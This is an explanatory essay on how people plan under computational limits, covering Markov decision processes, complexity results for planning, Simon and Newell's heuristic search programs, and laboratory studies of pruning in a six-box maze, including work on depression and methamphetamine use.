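# Human planning shortcuts, the cost of computation, and what they imply for AI systems

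## Why can't an agent simply compute the best plan?

Planning is choosing what to do by working out in advance where different actions would lead. A driver comparing two routes is planning, and so is a chess program. In most such cases a best plan exists, and someone with unlimited patience could find it by checking every possibility. Since nobody has that patience, people take shortcuts: they look only a few steps ahead, drop options that begin badly and break long jobs into parts. Psychologists have documented these habits in the laboratory. Some argue that the habits come close to the best anyone could do given the time and effort that thinking takes, a view known as resource-rational analysis. AI systems face the same rapid growth in possibilities, but with different hardware and training. Whether we should expect them to fall short of ideal choice in the way people do depends first on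 what the ideal is and how much computation it takes to reach.

### What "best" means

Researchers usually describe a planning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) illustrates these with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how tidy the lab is and whether mail is waiting. Actions are what the robot can do, such as moving to the next room. Transitions are the probabilities that an action will lead to each possible next state. For example, an attempt to move might succeed nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was. Rewards are numbers for how good or bad each step is. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state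 contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future.

A plan, in the plainest case, is a sequence of actions. Where chance intervenes a fixed sequence can go wrong, so the agent needs a rule that gives an action for every state it might reach; the technical word is policy. Expected-utility maximization means choosing the plan whose probability-weighted total reward is highest. In the 1950s Richard Bellman showed that this total obeys a recursive equation. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, give the version for a fixed number of steps, here in slightly different notation:

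Vₙ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ₋₁(s′) ], with V₀(s) = 0

Vₙ(s) is the most reward that an agent in state s can expect to collect in n more steps. The agent can compute it by adding each action a's immediate reward R to the average value of the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities P, and keeping the largest result. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards, unless it is set to 1, which makes all steps count equally.

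A small game illustrates the equation. The player chooses the left or right button three times, and each press wins or loses points. The game's decision tree, a diagram with states as nodes and actions as branches, has eight paths.

| First press | Second press | Third press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (−70) | Left (+140) | Left (−20) | 50 |
| Left (−70) | Left (+140) | Right (+20) | 90 |
| Left (−70) | Right (+20) | Left (−20) | −70 |
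| Left (−70) | Right (+20) | Right (−70) | −120 |
| Right (−20) | Left (+20) | Left (+20) | 20 |
| Right (−20) | Left (+20) | Right (−20) | −20 |
| Right (−20) | Right (−20) | Left (+20) | −20 |
| Right (−20) | Right (−20) | Right (−70) | −110 |

A player can find the best plan by working backward from the last press. Before that press, the player is in one of four places, where the better button is worth −20 after left-right and +20 after any other pair of presses. After an opening left, pressing left again earns 140 and leads to a place worth 20, for a total of 160, while pressing right comes to 20 − 20 = 0. After an opening right, the better button is left, worth 20 + 20 = 40. Opening with left therefore totals −70 + 160 = 90 and opening with right totals −20 + 40 = 20, so the best plan is left, left, right.

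The same method works when outcomes are uncertain, using expected values. Suppose the press that gives +140 does so only 40% of the time and otherwise gives nothing. Its expected value is then 0.4 × 140 = 56, so opening with left is worth −70 + 56 + 20 = 6, and the player should open with right instead.

### How fast the tree grows

A person can check eight paths by hand in a minute, but an agent with K options at each of N steps faces Kᴺ sequences (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026, in their review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*). Eight binary choices give 2⁸ = 256 sequences. That was the longest problem in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), which asked volunteers to move around a maze of six boxes for points. In chess, each player has thirty-odd moves available, so looking d moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately,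 means considering about 30ᵈ sequences. That is 810,000 sequences for four moves and about 590 trillion for ten. A program that checked a million sequences a second would need almost 19 years to look ten moves ahead and more than five centuries to look eleven ahead.

Different paths often lead to the same state, so an agent using Bellman's equation needs to compute only one value per state for each number of steps remaining, however many paths arrive there. The maze had six states with two exits each, so planning eight steps takes 6 × 2 × 8 = 96 small evaluations, compared with 256 complete sequences. Planning twenty steps takes 240 evaluations, compared with more than a million sequences. The number of paths therefore cannot be the whole reason why planning is hard, and the number of states matters more.

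### What complexity theory establishes

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size ("polynomial time"), and intractable if it grows faster than any such power, as 2ⁿ does. A fully observed Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the current state, is tractable. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) explain in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that it can be rewritten as a linear program and solved in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the number of bits in the probabilities and costs. For a fixed number of steps, Bellman's recursion also takes polynomial time, provided the number of steps is not enormous. Balaji and colleagues proved that without this limit, when the number of steps is given in binary and a few digits can stand for a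 very long future, finding the best first action is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

The bigger difficulty is that the number of states usually grows exponentially with the length of the description. The office robot has five locations, five levels of tidiness and four yes-or-no features, which makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. Adding ten yes-or-no features would bring it to 409,600 states, and adding thirty would bring it to about 430 billion, though the written description would be only a page longer. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states can therefore still take time exponential in the length of the description. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report that for problems in this compact form, deciding whether a good enough plan exists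 is EXPTIME-complete in general, even with full observation. If the plan may take only polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

A robot that can't tell whether there is mail unless it is in the mail room has to act on partial information. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that finding the best policy under partial observation is PSPACE-complete for a finite number of steps, even when the problem lists its states one by one. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. With no observations at all, finding the best policy is NP-complete.

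The other result applies even when nothing is random or hidden. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a notation in which the world is a list of true-or-false conditions and each action has preconditions and effects. For example, to deliver coffee the robot must be in the office holding coffee, and afterwards it holds none. Deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even if each action has just two preconditions and two effects, because the shortest plan can be exponentially long. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) still start from this result in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*. Bylander's algorithm tries every possible state as a midpoint and checks whether one plan leads from the start to the midpoint and another from the midpoint to the goal, splitting each half again in the same way. It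 holds only a few states in memory at once, but it may have to try a vast number of midpoints.

Some restrictions make the problem easy. If no action has preconditions, an agent can find a plan in polynomial time. But finding the *shortest* plan is still NP-complete once each action can change two conditions, so finding the best plan can take much more computation than finding one that reaches the goal.

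### What rests on unproved assumptions

Mathematicians proved long ago that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time algorithm, so the EXPTIME-complete problems, which are the hardest in that class, are intractable. The PSPACE-complete problems are intractable if P ≠ PSPACE, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Nearly everyone in the field believes this, but it was unproved when Bylander wrote. It would follow from P ≠ NP, which was still open when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed the question in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 3, 2026).

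The Exponential Time Hypothesis, another popular assumption, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it by publishing an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, with a computer-checked proof. None of the planning results above used the hypothesis, and the new algorithm doesn't make planning any easier in practice. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow notes that the algorithm yields nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ time for n cities. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers every input that could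 fit in a computer.

These results all concern the worst case. They mean that any exact algorithm will be slow on *some* inputs, but they don't establish how common those inputs are. For example, Klee and Minty showed in 1972 that the simplex method for linear programs can take exponentially many steps, but people kept using it because it seldom does. The polynomial-time alternatives available when Littman, Dean and Kaelbling wrote were so slow that hardly anyone used them. Fortnow makes the same point about P ≠ NP, which could be true even if existing solvers handle the problems people care about well.

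Bylander concluded from this that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations." That seems right, and it rules out any theory on which people find the exact best plan for every problem. But it doesn't show that they must miss the best plan in a six-box maze, where 96 evaluations are enough to find it, and only experiments can settle whether they do.

### Acting without the whole tree

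An agent that can't compute the best plan but still has to act can stop the recursion early. It follows each branch for a few steps, then applies an evaluation function, which quickly estimates how good the resulting state is. In chess, a crude evaluation function counts the pieces left on the board. In Bellman's equation, this means setting V₀ to the estimate instead of 0. The agent must still decide which branches to extend first (best-first search, for instance, extends the most promising) and when to stop. Researchers formalize this sequential decision problem as a metalevel Markov decision process, in which the actions are steps of thinking.

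The agent can also skip the tree altogether and rely on values stored from past experience, which is called model-free choice. For example, it might press a button again because that button has usually produced a reward. Model-based choice instead simulates the consequences of each action. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, simulation is slow but works even in states the agent has never encountered, while stored values are fast to use but require past experience.

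The standard experiment for distinguishing model-free from model-based learning is the two-step task. A participant picks one of two symbols, each of which usually leads to its own second screen but occasionally to the other's, then picks again and may win money. Suppose the first choice leads to the less likely screen and the participant wins. A model-free learner will tend to repeat that first choice because it was followed by a win, whereas a model-based learner will tend to switch because the other symbol is more likely to lead back to the winning screen. People's behaviour looked like a mixture of both, but this interpretation is less secure than it once seemed. Some researchers have argued that a sophisticated model-free learner can produce the model-based pattern, and others that planning with a mistaken picture of the task can produce behaviour that looks model-free.

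Storing values in advance doesn't avoid the worst case either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that when an agent can only partly observe its environment, it most likely can't act optimally with only polynomial time and memory once the task begins, even after unlimited preparation.

### Three ways to depart from the ideal

"Irrational planning" can mean several things, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

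The simplest consequence of a shortcut is a shortfall, where the agent earns less than it would have with the best plan. In the button game, a player who refuses to look past a large loss will never press left first, and so earns at most 20 instead of the possible 90. But a shortcut doesn't always cause a shortfall. In one version of the maze used by Huys and colleagues, there was always an equally good route around the large losses, so volunteers could ignore whatever lay behind them without earning less.

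A framing effect occurs when someone chooses differently because the same problem is described differently. A player who looks one step ahead opens with right, because −20 beats −70, and ends with 20. If the first two presses are instead presented as a single choice among four pairs (left-left for +70, left-right for −50, right-left for 0, right-right for −40), the same player picks left-left and ends with 90, even though all eight paths and their totals are unchanged. An expected-utility maximizer gets 90 under both descriptions. Someone who pressed right three times under either description would show no framing effect but would lose 110 points.

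Time inconsistency is abandoning one's own plan as time passes, with no new information from the world. Bellman's equation rules this out, except in ties, because the value of the best plan already includes the best continuation from every state it might reach. It can happen, though, when an agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead. In a version of the game where either final press after left-left loses 200 points, a player who looks two steps ahead sees −70 + 140 and plans to press left twice. After the first press, the player can also see the third, which makes the plan look terrible, so the player switches to right and finishes on −70. Starting with right would have earned 20. The later calculation arguably gives this player new information, but it would give none to an agent with unlimited computing power, because every number was visible from the start.

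Huys and colleagues found something close to this in people. In one version of the maze, a large loss was worth taking for the reward that followed. Volunteers often took the loss when it came at the start of a three-move problem, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem. Someone who planned that way and then replanned with three moves left would switch to taking the loss. But the comparison is between separate problems, so it doesn't show anyone dropping a plan halfway through.

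## What shortcuts did the first computer models of problem solving propose?

In the 1950s, researchers began to ask how anyone solves a problem too large to compute. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, first studied ordinary decisions such as selling a house. He then worked with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw to write programs that solved logic problems while searching only a tiny part of the possibilities.

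### Stopping at good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing complicated choices do the calculations needed to maximize expected utility. Someone selling a house might instead decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much. Simon called this threshold an aspiration level, and in 1956 he called the strategy satisficing. The aspiration level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a seller who gets no acceptable offers will eventually settle for less.

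How much the seller loses depends on the threshold. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and the seller must take the third if they refuse the first two. The third offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. Reaching the second day is therefore worth $16,000 on average, so on the first day the seller should accept only $18,000. This policy earns $16,667 on average. A satisficer who takes the first offer of at least $15,000 averages $16,333, only 2% less, while one who would accept $12,000 averages $15,000.

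Simon derived a general rule that the best price to hold out for equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing an offer and waiting for more. But calculating that price requires nearly complete knowledge of the odds of future offers. He thought real sellers start with a high price, watch the offers that come in and adjust.

The savings can be much larger in chess. Simon estimated that a sequence of eight moves by each player allows about 10²⁴ variations. When he searched two positions for a line leading to a clearly won game, not necessarily the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations.

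### A program that proved theorems

The Logic Theorist was a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic using heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing that it will succeed. The most important was to work backward from the theorem to be proved. To prove B, the program could look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. It could also link two implications. To prove "p implies p", it could start from the known theorem "p implies (p or p)", which left only "(p or p) implies p", an axiom.

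Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, gave the program 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic, in the book's order. It proved 38 of them, and about half of those proofs took less than a minute each. They estimated that their main exhaustive method would have taken hundreds or thousands of years to prove theorems that the program proved in minutes.

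The program's success also depended on which earlier theorems it had in memory. It proved one theorem in about 10 seconds when it had all the earlier ones, failed when it had only the axioms, and succeeded in 15 minutes when it had the axioms and one earlier theorem as a hint. Extra knowledge could also slow it down. Another theorem took 45 minutes when the program had all the earlier results to try, but only 15 when it had the axioms and a single theorem. Newell and his coauthors pointed out that people also benefit from hints and get stuck in a particular approach.

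The comparison was loose because the program was built to prove theorems and hadn't been fitted to data from people. Its success showed that selective search was *enough* to solve such problems, which many psychologists had doubted, but people might search selectively in some other way.

### Working back from the goal

Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, separated the method of solving a problem from the facts about any particular problem. They described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). Its main method was means-ends analysis, which VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, sets out in roughly these steps:

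1. Compare the current state with the goal. If there is no difference, stop.
2. Pick the largest difference and find an operator, meaning a type of action, that would reduce it.
3. If something prevents the action, make removing the obstacle a subgoal and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise carry out the action and start again.

The standard illustration is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that researchers now give to language models too. Three disks are stacked on the leftmost of three pegs, from largest at the bottom to smallest at the top. The solver must move them all to the rightmost peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

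The largest difference is that the large disk is on the wrong peg. The solver can't move it yet because the other two disks are on top, so the first subgoal is to move the medium disk to the middle peg. The small disk blocks that move, so the next subgoal is to shift the small disk to the right peg, which the solver can do at once.

| Move | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1. Small disk, left to right | Free the medium disk |
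| 2. Medium disk, left to middle | Free the large disk |
| 3. Small disk, right to middle | Clear the right peg |
| 4. Large disk, left to right | Put the large disk in place |
| 5. Small disk, middle to left | Free the medium disk |
| 6. Medium disk, middle to right | Put the medium disk in place |
| 7. Small disk, left to right | Put the small disk in place |

The three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least seven moves. The third move takes the small disk off the peg where it must end up, so a solver that required visible progress at every step would not make it. A solver using means-ends analysis does make it, because the large disk needs that peg. This takes memory, since the solver is already tracking three goals, one for each disk, before the first move.

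The four-disk puzzle has only 81 possible arrangements, and the five-disk puzzle only 243. Yet Simon and Newell report that adults have to work at four disks and that most find five very difficult. They concluded that people can manage, or will put up with, very little trial and error. Their report appears in *Human Problem Solving*, an article drawn from their 1972 book of the same name.

### Choosing which branch to open

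Means-ends analysis needs a goal to compare the current state with. The three-press button game from the previous section has points but no goal state, so a player has to search its decision tree. Opening a node means looking at the actions available there and what each would earn. Breadth-first search opens every node at one depth before going any deeper. Depth-first search follows one path to the end, then backs up to the nearest untried branch. Best-first search always opens the unopened node with the highest value according to an evaluation function, which in this game is the points won so far.

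The game has seven nodes at which the player must choose. If the first two methods try left before right, the three methods open the nodes in these orders, where LR means the position after pressing left and then right:

| Method | Order |
|---|---|
| Breadth-first | Start, L, R, LL, LR, RL, RR |
| Depth-first | Start, L, LL, LR, R, RL, RR |
| Best-first | Start, R, RL, RR, L, LL, LR |

Best-first search starts on the right because losing 20 points looks better than losing 70. After opening three nodes, it has found a complete plan worth 20, and a player willing to settle for 20 would stop there and miss the plan worth 90. Depth-first search finds the plan worth 90 after three nodes, but only because it happened to start on the left. All three methods find the best plan if they open every node, so the order affects the choice only when the player stops early.

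The methods also need different amounts of memory. Depth-first search has to remember one path and the untried branches along it, while the other two keep a list of every unopened node, which can become very long. Simon and Newell used this difference to explain why the chess players studied by Adriaan de Groot followed one line of moves at a time and then returned to the starting position. A chess program that kept a list of positions and returned to the most promising one seemed to search more efficiently. But people can hold only about seven symbols in short-term memory, by Simon and Newell's estimate, and need five to ten seconds to store one in long-term memory. Following one line at a time may therefore be sensible for a person even if it is inefficient for a computer.

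### Comparing the programs with people

To find out whether people solve problems the way the programs do, Newell and Simon asked participants to think aloud, talking continuously as they worked. The researchers then compared each transcript, called a protocol, with the steps a program took.

One of Simon and Newell's puzzles was to replace letters with digits so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT is a correct sum, given that D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, and someone who tried five a minute would need seven weeks to try them all. Many people finish within ten minutes. They start with the column that has the fewest unknowns, D + D, which gives T = 0 and a carry of 1, and use each answer to narrow down the next column. Simon and Newell found that people filled in the letters in roughly the same order, as a solver with little memory who took one step at a time would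 have to. But the arithmetic largely determines that order, and Simon and Newell acknowledged that when behaviour fits a task well, we can learn more from it about the task than about the mind doing it.

A protocol can also be informative where the solver gets stuck. VanLehn gave a nine-year-old girl a puzzle about three men, weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds, who must cross a river in a boat that carries 200 pounds. She sent the two lighter men over and then stopped, saying that she couldn't send the heavy man because someone had to sail the boat back. VanLehn's means-ends simulation reached the same obstacle and made returning the boat a subgoal. The match is close, but it comes from one child who never had to backtrack from a dead end, and the simulation included two heuristics made for this puzzle, one of which was to get as many men as possible onto the far bank.

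In missionaries and cannibals, a harder version, three of each must cross in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. The shortest solution takes eleven crossings. After the fifth, four people are across, and the only legal moves are to undo the last crossing or to send one missionary and one cannibal back. Every other return trip in the solution takes one person. People tend to stall here, where the correct move looks like a step backward.

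Water-jug problems pose the same difficulty. Suppose an eight-pint jug is full, a five-pint and a three-pint jug are empty, and the goal is four pints in each of the two larger jugs. Filling the five-pint jug leaves three pints in the eight-pint jug, so both are one pint off. But on the shortest route, which takes seven pours, their combined difference from the goal then rises from two pints to six before it falls to zero.

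Atwood and Polson (1976), in *A process model for water jug problems*, accounted well for people's behaviour with a relative of the General Problem Solver that chose one move at a time, without planning ahead or setting subgoals. Jeffries, Polson and colleagues (1977), in *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, extended the model to four versions of that puzzle with different cover stories. The story didn't affect how many legal moves people needed, but it greatly affected how many illegal moves they attempted. The extended model accounted for both results by combining means-ends heuristics with assumptions about memory and a process for detecting illegal moves.

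### Objections and replies

Critics of think-aloud studies object that what people say is only indirectly related to the mental operations behind their choices. Newell and colleagues replied that talking is behaviour, just as circling an answer on a test is, and that what researchers may infer from it is a separate question. Later models also reproduced people's eye movements and the pauses between their moves, which makes the match between models and people harder to dismiss as a product of talking. Still, many different sequences of thoughts could lead to the same moves.

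Another worry is that a program detailed enough to fit one person may fit nobody else. Newell and colleagues accepted that each program describes one individual in one kind of situation, and they hoped to find similarities across programs. By 1970 they had made intensive comparisons only in chess, logic and letter arithmetic. Jeffries and colleagues partly answered the worry by applying a model of one family of puzzles to another, though only after adding to it. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, accepted means-ends analysis as a general description of human thinking but argued that the theory also needed rules of varying strength to explain why people's behaviour varies and why they improve with practice.

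Search explains insight problems less well. In a classic example, people have to fix a candle to a wall using a box of tacks. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf, and people find it quickly once they stop seeing the box as just a container. Searching through a fixed set of actions doesn't explain how they come to see the box differently. Some researchers have replied that insight is a change in how the solver represents the problem. For instance, counting the matches in a knockout tournament with 109 players is tedious if you draw up the pairings, but trivial once you notice that each match eliminates one player, so there must be 108.

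That seems plausible, but the difficulty then becomes explaining how people arrive at a representation. Simon and Newell admitted they had only fragments of an answer. But they rejected the claim that problem solving consists only of choosing a representation, because people who have solved one chess problem or logic proof don't find the next one trivial.

### Why these heuristics?

The early programs showed that a few heuristics could solve many problems, but they did not explain why people use those heuristics and not others. People seem to choose one move at a time in water jug problems, while the Tower of Hanoi is hard to solve without subgoals, and the theory had no general way to predict which method someone would use on a new task. Kuperwajs and colleagues make the same criticism of later work on planning, in which researchers mostly tested heuristics suggested by their own intuition.

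It was also unclear how people choose the settings, such as how good an option must be or how long to keep looking. In 1955 Simon came close to an answer when he observed that if we could measure the benefits of a choice and the cost of finding alternatives on the same scale, we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But he didn't pursue the idea, because he thought people generally don't know those costs.

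## Do people stop considering branches that begin badly?

People often stop considering branches that begin badly, at least in the laboratory, and this can cost them money. The main evidence comes from the six-box maze, which Huys and colleagues used to test whether people who come to a large loss while imagining a sequence of moves stop there and never consider what lies beyond it. This shortcut is a form of pruning, which means dropping a branch of the decision tree without evaluating the rest of it. Every move in the maze gained or lost points, so the researchers could calculate the best sequence for each problem and how many points people lost by using the shortcut.

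### The maze and its three groups

Forty-six volunteers, with an average age of 24, used two keys to move between boxes on a screen. They first learned the connections, and they couldn't continue until they had reached a target box in nine out of ten attempts. Then they learned each move's effect on their score, which was a gain of 140 or 20 points, a loss of 20, or a large loss. Each problem started in a random box and lasted between two and eight moves. In half the problems, volunteers had to enter the last two to four moves together, without seeing the results in between, so they had to plan ahead.

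The large loss was 140 points for 15 volunteers, 100 for 16 and 70 for 15. The connections and all the other gains and losses were the same. The effect is clearest in a three-move problem that Huys and colleagues describe, where one good route includes a large loss and another avoids it.

| Large loss | Route through the loss | Route around it | Cost of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | −140 − 20 + 140 = −20 | −20 + 20 − 20 = −20 | 0 |
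| 100 | −100 − 20 + 140 = 20 | −20 + 20 − 20 = −20 | 40 |
| 70 | −70 − 20 + 140 = 50 | −20 + 20 − 20 = −20 | 70 |

In the 140-point group's version of the maze, players never gave up points by avoiding large losses. As the loss gets smaller, the reward behind it outweighs it by more, so a player who never looks past the loss gives up more points.

Volunteers in the 140-point group reliably went around the loss in this problem. Those in the 70-point group usually went through it, except when it came late in a longer problem, as the first section described. In problems with four or five moves, volunteers were more likely to find a best sequence containing a large loss if the loss came in the first half. The researchers found no such difference in longer problems, but had few cases to compare.

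### Four models of the search

Someone might avoid a path because they stopped considering it when they reached the loss, but they might also be unable to look that far ahead, dislike losses more than they like gains, or act from habit. Huys and colleagues fitted increasingly complex models to people's choices and compared the models using a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters.

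The first model, full lookahead, is Bellman's equation without chance or discounting:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value of making move a from box s, and a′ stands for the moves available from the next box, s′. In the model, the probability of each move is proportional to e^(βQ), so a player usually but not always picks the better move, and β sets how strongly value affects the choice. In 77% of choices, full lookahead gave the higher value to the move the person made, compared with 50% for guessing.

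The second model adds a chance g that the search stops after any move and counts everything beyond as zero:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1 − g) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The chance of continuing, 1 − g, takes the place of the discount factor in Bellman's equation, so people who sometimes stop early behave like people who care less about later rewards. This is an approximation, because averaging over every way of cutting the tree would take far too much computation. The model did better than full lookahead and much better than a model-free alternative.

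The third model tests for pruning by giving large losses their own chance of stopping, h:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1 − x) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), where x = h after a large loss and x = g after any other move

To see what this does, take the route through the 70-point loss and suppose that g = 0.2 and h = 0.5. The player always counts the loss itself, has a 50% chance of considering the second move, and has a 50% × 80% = 40% chance of considering the third:

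−70 + 0.5 × (−20) + 0.4 × 140 = −70 − 10 + 56 = −24

The route around the loss comes to −20 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.64 × (−20) = −16.8. This player therefore goes around and ends up with −20 instead of 50. If large losses had no special effect, so that h was also 0.2, the route through the loss would come to 3.6 and the player would take it. With g at 0.2, the player goes around once h exceeds about 0.42.

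The pruning model fitted better than the second model, but it missed one odd habit. Moving from box 6 to box 1 costs 20 points and opens the way to a gain of 140. Volunteers made this move more than 90% of the time when they had at least two moves left, which was sensible. But they also made it about 40% of the time when it was their *last* move, and so lost 20 points when they could have gained 20. The fourth model therefore adds a learned attraction to boxes that have led to good results before:

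Total value = Q(s, a) + ω · V(s′)

V(s′) is a running average of what followed when the player was in box s′, regardless of how many moves were left, and ω is the strength of the attraction. This model had the best score and matched 91% of choices.

Pruning accounts for only part of the rise from 77% to 91%, which comes from all three additions together. The researchers also fitted the models to the same choices they used to count matches. Comparing the two chances of stopping gives better evidence, since h was higher than g in 40 of the 46 volunteers.

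### Is it just a dislike of losses?

Many people are loss averse: a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them. Loss aversion can look just like pruning. Consider a path with outcomes of −20, −100 and then +140, for a total of 20. Someone who stops looking ahead at the large loss values the path at −120. Someone who considers all three moves but feels the loss of 100 as if it were 240 also gets −20 − 240 + 140 = −120.

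Loss aversion and pruning can be told apart by looking at choices across many problems. A loss-averse player still counts the reward that follows a large loss, so a big enough reward will change their mind, while a player who stops planning at the loss won't notice the reward. When the large loss comes on the last move, there is nothing after it to prune, but a loss-averse player will still accept a lower total to avoid it.

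Loss aversion alone doesn't explain the results. Huys and colleagues gave their models a separate weight for each of the four payments, which allowed for any degree of loss aversion. Volunteers seemed to weigh the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as the largest gain. But adding a separate chance of stopping after large losses still improved these models, whereas adding the weights to the best model did not improve it.

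### Why the researchers called it a reflex

Huys and colleagues described this pruning as Pavlovian. A stimulus triggers a Pavlovian response automatically, whether or not the response does any good. For example, pigeons will keep pecking at a light that signals food even when each peck cancels the food.

If people pruned only when the saved effort was worth the lost income, the 70-point group should have pruned least, because it lost the most income through pruning. Volunteers in that group were more willing to take a path through a large loss, but this may be because a loss of 70 is less unpleasant than a loss of 140. The model reproduced the difference without changing the chance of stopping, and giving each group its own parameters didn't improve the model enough to justify them.

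This is reasonable evidence that people didn't adjust their pruning to how much they lost by it during the experiment, but weaker evidence that they can't. The groups were small, each volunteer faced only one size of large loss, and the analysis covered just 24 problems per person. A fixed rule might also be sensible, because working out whether a branch is worth pruning takes thought too. In some later models, pruning follows from the value of the information that further thinking would provide.

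Evidence from a different kind of task also suggests that automatic reactions to threat can vary in strength. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan and colleagues had people in virtual reality approach or withdraw from objects that might give them a mild electric shock. The model that best explained their choices and reaction times was one in which fear had less influence as outcomes became more predictable. The task didn't require planning several moves ahead, so the result is only indirect evidence about pruning.

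### Pruning, depression and drug use

Huys and colleagues were also testing a theory about depression. In 2008 Peter Dayan and Quentin Huys had proposed that serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, helps people break off unpleasant lines of thought. On this theory, people prone to depression rely heavily on pruning, and when their serotonin falls they prune less, dwell on bad outcomes and come to see the world as worse than it is. The 2012 volunteers were all healthy, but some reported mild symptoms of depression, and those with more symptoms pruned more. The researchers had also expected pruning to be linked with neuroticism, an established risk factor for depression, but didn't find a link.

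*A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) tested the theory on 30 depressed people who weren't taking antidepressants and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned strongly, with a roughly 0.6 chance of stopping after a large loss. The groups didn't differ, and pruning had no relation to the severity of depression. The data were nearly four times as likely if the two groups pruned equally as if they didn't. The depressed participants had mild or moderate symptoms, so the theory might still hold for severe depression, but it now has little support. The large loss was always 140 points, so the study couldn't show whether depressed people keep pruning when doing so earns them fewer points.

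Unlike the 2012 model, the best model in this study had no learned attraction to boxes and needed separate weights for gains and losses. The large gain counted about three times as much as the large loss, the reverse of loss aversion. The weights seem to depend on what else is in the model, since the large loss appeared to matter more when Faulkner and colleagues left pruning out. They acknowledge that the task doesn't cleanly separate pruning from a taste for risk. I am therefore more confident that people prune than I am in any particular estimate of how much.

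According to Faulkner and colleagues, a 2017 study by Lally and colleagues found that pruning involves two parts of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. One of them, the subgenual part, is overactive in depression. That made the link between pruning and depression more plausible, but it doesn't settle whether pruning is a reflex.

A later study, *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* (Lavalley, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), did find a difference between groups. It compared 40 people in treatment for methamphetamine use with 49 healthy people. The large loss was 70 points, so pruning lowered people's scores. The researchers measured pruning as h − g, the extra chance of stopping after a large loss, which averaged 0.33 in the methamphetamine group and 0.15 in the healthy group. The general chance of stopping,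 g, was about the same in both. When the best path contained a large loss, the methamphetamine group found it 19% of the time and the healthy group 35%, but the groups did about equally well on other problems. This suggests that the methamphetamine group had trouble looking past losses rather than looking ahead in general.

The methamphetamine group also remembered the maze less well afterwards, but the difference in pruning remained when the researchers controlled for memory. The study can't establish whether drug use increases pruning or people who prune more are more likely to use drugs. Pruning may also have helped some drug users. Those who pruned more reported less severe consequences from their drug use, perhaps because they were quicker to reject actions with immediate bad results, such as committing a crime to get drugs.

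The healthy people in this study had about a 0.33 chance of stopping after a large loss, well below the 0.6 that Faulkner and colleagues found when pruning didn't reduce people's reward. We would expect this difference if people prune less when pruning reduces their reward more. But Lavalley and colleagues also used shorter problems and gave people a fixed nine seconds to plan, so the comparison is only suggestive.

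### Dropping unlikely branches

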